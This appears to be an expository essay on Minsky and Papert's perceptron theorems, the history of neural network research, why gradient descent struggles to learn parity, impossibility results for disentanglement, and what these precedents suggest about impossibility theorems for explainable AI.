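1. Suppose a perceptron of order k computes parity. We can write each association unit's answer as a sum of products of at most k inputs. For example, XOR equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.
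2. Shuffling the inputs does not change how many are on, so the perceptron still gives the right answer after any shuffle. Average the output unit's sum over all possible shuffles. Every sum in the average is on the correct side of the threshold, so the average is too.
3. The averaged sum depends only on the number m of inputs that are on, and it is a polynomial in m of degree at most k.
4. This polynomial must be above the threshold when m is odd but not when m is even. It therefore has to cross the threshold n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can do so at most k times, so k is at least n.

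Parity is easy to compute if each unit can receive every input. One way is to have unit j turn on when at least j inputs are on, and to give the units weights that alternate between +1 and −1. With three inputs on, the weighted sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 0. Twenty such units are enough for 20 inputs.

If the association units can only compute ANDs, however, parity on 20 inputs takes 1,048,575 of them, one for every nonempty group of inputs. When all the inputs outside a group are off, only the ANDs of inputs within the group can be on, and the perceptron must compute the group's parity from them. By the theorem, one of them must be the AND of the whole group.

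Connectedness is the property that all the points that are on form a single figure. Its order also grows without limit as the retina gets larger. The argument is simplest for perceptrons whose association units each receive input from only a small circular patch. It uses figures made of three long parallel lines, with a short stroke at each end that joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom line. The figure is connected unless both strokes lead to the same line, which leaves the remaining line separate.

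No patch contains both ends, so moving either the left or the right stroke changes the output unit's sum by a fixed amount for that stroke. The perceptron would have to compute XOR by adding these two amounts, which the four inequalities rule out.

Combining two easy tasks can also produce a hard one. If the retina is divided into three equal parts, A, B and C, checking whether A has more active points than C takes order 1, and so does checking whether B has more than C. But no fixed order is enough to check whether both are true on retinas of every size. Another layer makes this simple, because two perceptrons can each make one comparison and a third unit can output 1 if both are true.

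Some of the results were positive. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, says that more than half of *Perceptrons* describes surprising things that perceptrons can do. For example, a small one can distinguish triangles from squares.

### What the theorems left open

By the 1960s researchers already knew that extra layers could solve problems like XOR, according to Olazaran, who cites a 1961 paper by Hawkins. They lacked a good way to train such networks. Rosenblatt's procedure for training the output unit's weights always finds a solution if one exists. It compares the output with the right answer, but no such comparison is possible for a hidden unit such as h, because the training examples do not specify what h should compute.

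Minsky and Papert wrote little about networks with more layers. They saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over, but they called it an important research problem to examine or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They also allowed that somebody might find a powerful learning theorem. In a 1971 report meant for funding agencies, they wrote that almost nothing was known about one type of network with a hidden layer, but that they believed it could do little more than a low-order perceptron. The 20-unit parity network is of this type, and no low-order perceptron can compute the same function.

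The theorems, the authors' guess and the conclusion that readers drew fared very differently:

| Claim | Basis in 1969 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Parity needs an association unit that looks at every input | Proof | Still true |
| The order of connectedness grows without limit | Proof | Still true |
| Adding layers will prove sterile | Intuitive judgement | Wrong |
| Neural networks in general are a dead end | Readers' inference | Wrong |

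Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that perceptron researchers had never considered the simple perceptron typical of the machines they wanted to build. He also doubted that parity and connectedness were fair tests, since people cannot judge them at a glance either. The book's cover showed two patterns, one connected and one not, that are almost impossible to tell apart by eye. The second objection made sense for a model of human perception, but it was less helpful to anyone who wanted a machine that could do these tasks.

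### Rivalry, money and the decline of research

Minsky and Rosenblatt had attended the same high school and were well known for arguing at conferences. The publicity around the perceptron made their rivalry worse. After a 1958 press event, the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which was paying for Rosenblatt's work, expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 researchers were seeking money for bigger machines but did not seem to be making progress, and that he and Papert then tried to work out what the machines could do. Papert admits that there was "some hostility" behind the research and that they thought perceptrons were a waste of funds. But he says most of their motivation was the more fundamental aim of finding out, with mathematical rigour, what one simple kind of machine can do.

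Whether the book ended the research is disputed. Minsky said in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". The dates in Olazaran's history do not support such a simple account. The group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966. Bernard Widrow, who led another main project, had already turned to signal processing. Rosenblatt, who died in 1971, kept working on perceptrons but could not get money for a large machine, because funders increasingly wanted practical results and the main source of large grants preferred symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules to manipulate symbols.

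The book cannot have caused departures that happened before it came out, although many of its arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s. Olazaran calls it the "last push". It probably did more to keep people from returning to the field than to drive them out. Some researchers in Europe, Japan and the United States kept working on neural networks through the 1970s.

Papert blames the misreading on AI researchers' habit of looking for one mechanism that would explain all intelligence. This habit led them to ask whether neural networks were good or bad, and so to take a result about particular tasks as a verdict on the whole approach. Olazaran argues that the step from single-layer perceptrons to all neural networks was social, not logical. His argument is convincing, but it applies only to the theorems' significance. Parity's order was proven, so Rosenblatt's supporters could dispute only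 whether parity mattered.

### What backpropagation changed

Backpropagation, which became popular in 1986, provided a practical way to train hidden units. It replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight slightly changes the output. The algorithm works backwards from the output to calculate how a change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. These adjustments improve the hidden units even though nobody specifies what they should compute.

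All the theorems in *Perceptrons* still hold. A network with one hidden layer still needs a hidden unit connected to every input to compute parity, but ordinary networks have many such units. A deeper network can compute parity without them. For eight inputs, four small XOR networks can each combine two inputs, two more can combine the four results, and a last one can produce the answer. Each unit then has only a few connections, but the network has several layers between the inputs and the output. In both cases, researchers used networks that the theorems did not cover.

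One of the early demonstrations was a network that learned XOR in 2,232 training cycles. Papert argued that the new demonstrations could easily have run on the computers of 1970 and that, because all the problems were tiny, nobody had shown that the networks would work at a realistic size. He warned that neural networks "scale very badly". This was wrong as a general forecast, since networks with billions of weights now work well, but it had some merit for certain tasks, including parity.

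### Why parity is still hard to learn

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Such a network can compute the parity of k inputs with k + 1 hidden units. But when it is trained from random weights by gradient descent with some random noise, it learns practically nothing unless the number of steps, or some other setting such as the network's width, grows exponentially with k. For almost all weights, a small adjustment hardly changes how well the output matches parity, so the noise outweighs the gradient and the weights move at random.

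Earlier proofs showed that for every learning method of a broad kind, there is some parity function, defined by a choice of relevant inputs, that the method cannot learn efficiently. This left open the possibility that a particular method could learn the parity of all the inputs. Shoshani and Shamir rule this out for the method they analyze by proving that it fails on every parity function with enough relevant inputs.

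The proof applies only to large problems. For a million steps and noise with a standard deviation of 1, its guarantee starts at about 2,200 inputs. In practice, training fails on much smaller problems. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, gave a small transformer 100,000 examples with 64 inputs each, 32 of which determined the answer. After 350 rounds of training, it did no better than always outputting a value midway between the two answers.

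Parity is easy for some methods to learn. Each example gives a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and a computer can solve such equations by the elimination method taught in school algebra. For 64 inputs, about 70 random examples are usually enough to find out which inputs matter.

Gradient descent can also succeed if the training data include intermediate steps. Kim and Suzuki combined the 32 relevant inputs in pairs, then combined the results in pairs until only the final answer remained. They prove that a simple transformer can learn parity in a single update if it receives the correct value of every step during training. In their experiments, a transformer trained this way solved the task, but one that had to build on its own earlier steps failed unless a mechanism stopped it from using poorly learned ones.

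The help can take other forms. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), transformers learned parity from worked examples that took the steps in different orders, and the data and training time they needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of relevant inputs. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains a model without supplying the steps. It starts with the parity of a few inputs, then adds one input at a time, so that the model can use its previous result as an intermediate step.

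*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a type of tree-shaped network that can be hard to train on parity even though no local minima of the kind it studies stand in the way. Local minima are points where training gets stuck because every small change makes the error worse. In these networks, training can instead stall at a point where the network has half learned the task. A downhill path leads on from there, but it starts out extremely flat.

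### A second precedent: disentangled factors

Some researchers want a method that can take unlabelled pictures and identify the separate factors that vary between them, such as an object's size and brightness. They call the method's output disentangled if each factor affects only one number in it. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that disentangling the factors without labels is impossible without further assumptions about both the method and the data.

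An example with two factors shows why. Suppose pictures of a disc vary in size s and brightness b, which are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Define

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2.

The variables u and v are also independent and follow the standard normal distribution. We can therefore describe the pictures in two ways. Either size and brightness vary separately, or u and v do, and each affects both size and brightness. Both descriptions imply the same pictures with the same frequencies. A method that returns s and b is right under the first description and wrong under the second, and we cannot tell which description is correct, however many pictures we have. The theorem extends this to any number of independent factors with continuous distributions, including distributions that change under rotation.

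Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not pick out the good models without labels. They stress that the theorem does not make the task impossible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit.

One kind of extra information is a pair of pictures that differ in only one factor. If someone photographs the same disc in two kinds of light, b changes and s stays the same, but u and v both change. Such pairs show that s and b are the right factors. Video is a natural source of them, since most things stay the same from one frame to the next. In 2020 Locatello and other colleagues proved that knowing how many factors differ within each pair, but not which ones, can be enough.

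Sparse autoencoders also search for concepts without using labels, but with the added assumption that only a few concepts are active at a time. This assumption removes the ambiguity in the example, because if s and b are usually zero, a mixture of them is active more often than either one alone. In Korznikov and colleagues' easier experiment, one kind of autoencoder succeeded on data that fitted the assumption, but whether the concepts inside language models fit it is an empirical question.

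### The argument from precedent

The optimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Minsky and Papert proved that perceptrons could not do certain tasks.
2. Neural networks later did those tasks.
3. The theorems about explanation are like the theorems about perceptrons.
4. Therefore, explanation methods will one day do what the theorems seem to rule out.

The first premise is true if we add the limit on order. The second is also true, but the successful networks were outside the class the theorems covered. The precedent therefore suggests at most that people may find successful explanation methods outside the classes today's theorems cover.

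The third premise is the weakest. Researchers could abandon low-order perceptrons because they wanted a machine that could recognise patterns and didn't need a particular design. A theorem about explanation is easy to avoid only if people can likewise give up one of its assumptions.

The forecast for explainable AI also depends on which precedent we choose. People remember the perceptron theorems because neural networks later succeeded, but no comparable success followed Wantzel's theorem on trisecting angles. One example cannot show how often researchers find a useful way around an impossibility theorem, so we have to look at each kind of theorem separately.

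Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem resembles the perceptron theorems most closely, because a user can drop attributions and test the model directly. A bank can similarly avoid most of the conflict between demands in Fokkema and colleagues' result by listing every change that works. Caraker and colleagues' result is different because the bank has to give up one of the original demands, however cleverly it computes the rankings.

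Some bounds on the length of an explanation depend on its form. Parity on 20 inputs has more than a million terms when written as a sum of ANDs, but "an odd number of inputs are on" explains it completely. Such a bound can disappear when someone finds a better form, much as the perceptron limits did. Bounds based on Kolmogorov complexity already cover every form that a computer can interpret, so a better notation will not avoid them. People have to settle for a partial explanation or a simpler model.

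Shoshani and Shamir's theorem covers only gradient descent, and Gaussian elimination can still learn parities. The hardness results for circuits cover every algorithm, provided that P differs from NP or that similar conjectures hold, so no shortcut can work on every network. The precedent is more encouraging about typical cases. Gradient descent fails on long parities but still trains excellent language models, so a search for circuits might also fail on the hardest networks and work on the ones people use. The theorems also assume that the analyst has to take the network as it is, whereas developers may be able to make the search easier, just as intermediate steps make parity easier to learn. For example, they could train a network to keep the parts responsible for a behaviour together.

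More powerful networks escaped the perceptron theorems, but the remedy for undecidability is to make the system less powerful. Questions about a system become undecidable when it is too powerful, and restricting it, for example with a time limit, avoids the problem. Bounds on explanation length are similar, since a more complex model needs a longer complete explanation.

### The theorems as a guide

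One can also draw the opposite lesson from 1969, that the theorems were right about the class of machines they covered and showed what had to change. An engineer who wanted the Mark 1 to compute parity could have learned from them that adding more association units with 40 connections each would never be enough, whatever the training procedure. The units needed more connections each, or the machine needed more layers. Papert recommends using the theorems this way, to identify the problems that a new kind of network has to avoid before anyone makes confident claims for it. Bottou, who wrote the foreword to a 2017 reissue of *Perceptrons*, would rather ask what Minsky and Papert understood that neural network researchers in the 1960s and 1980s missed than whether the book killed the research, which he calls the wrong question.

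Theorems about explanation can save the same kind of effort. A bank that wants to tell applicants whether a higher credit score would help has no reason to try one complete and linear attribution method after another. But knowing which premise to drop does not provide a method that works without it. By 1969, researchers knew that parity required wider connections or more layers, yet a practical way to train such networks became popular only in 1986. That method still cannot learn parity on long inputs without help.
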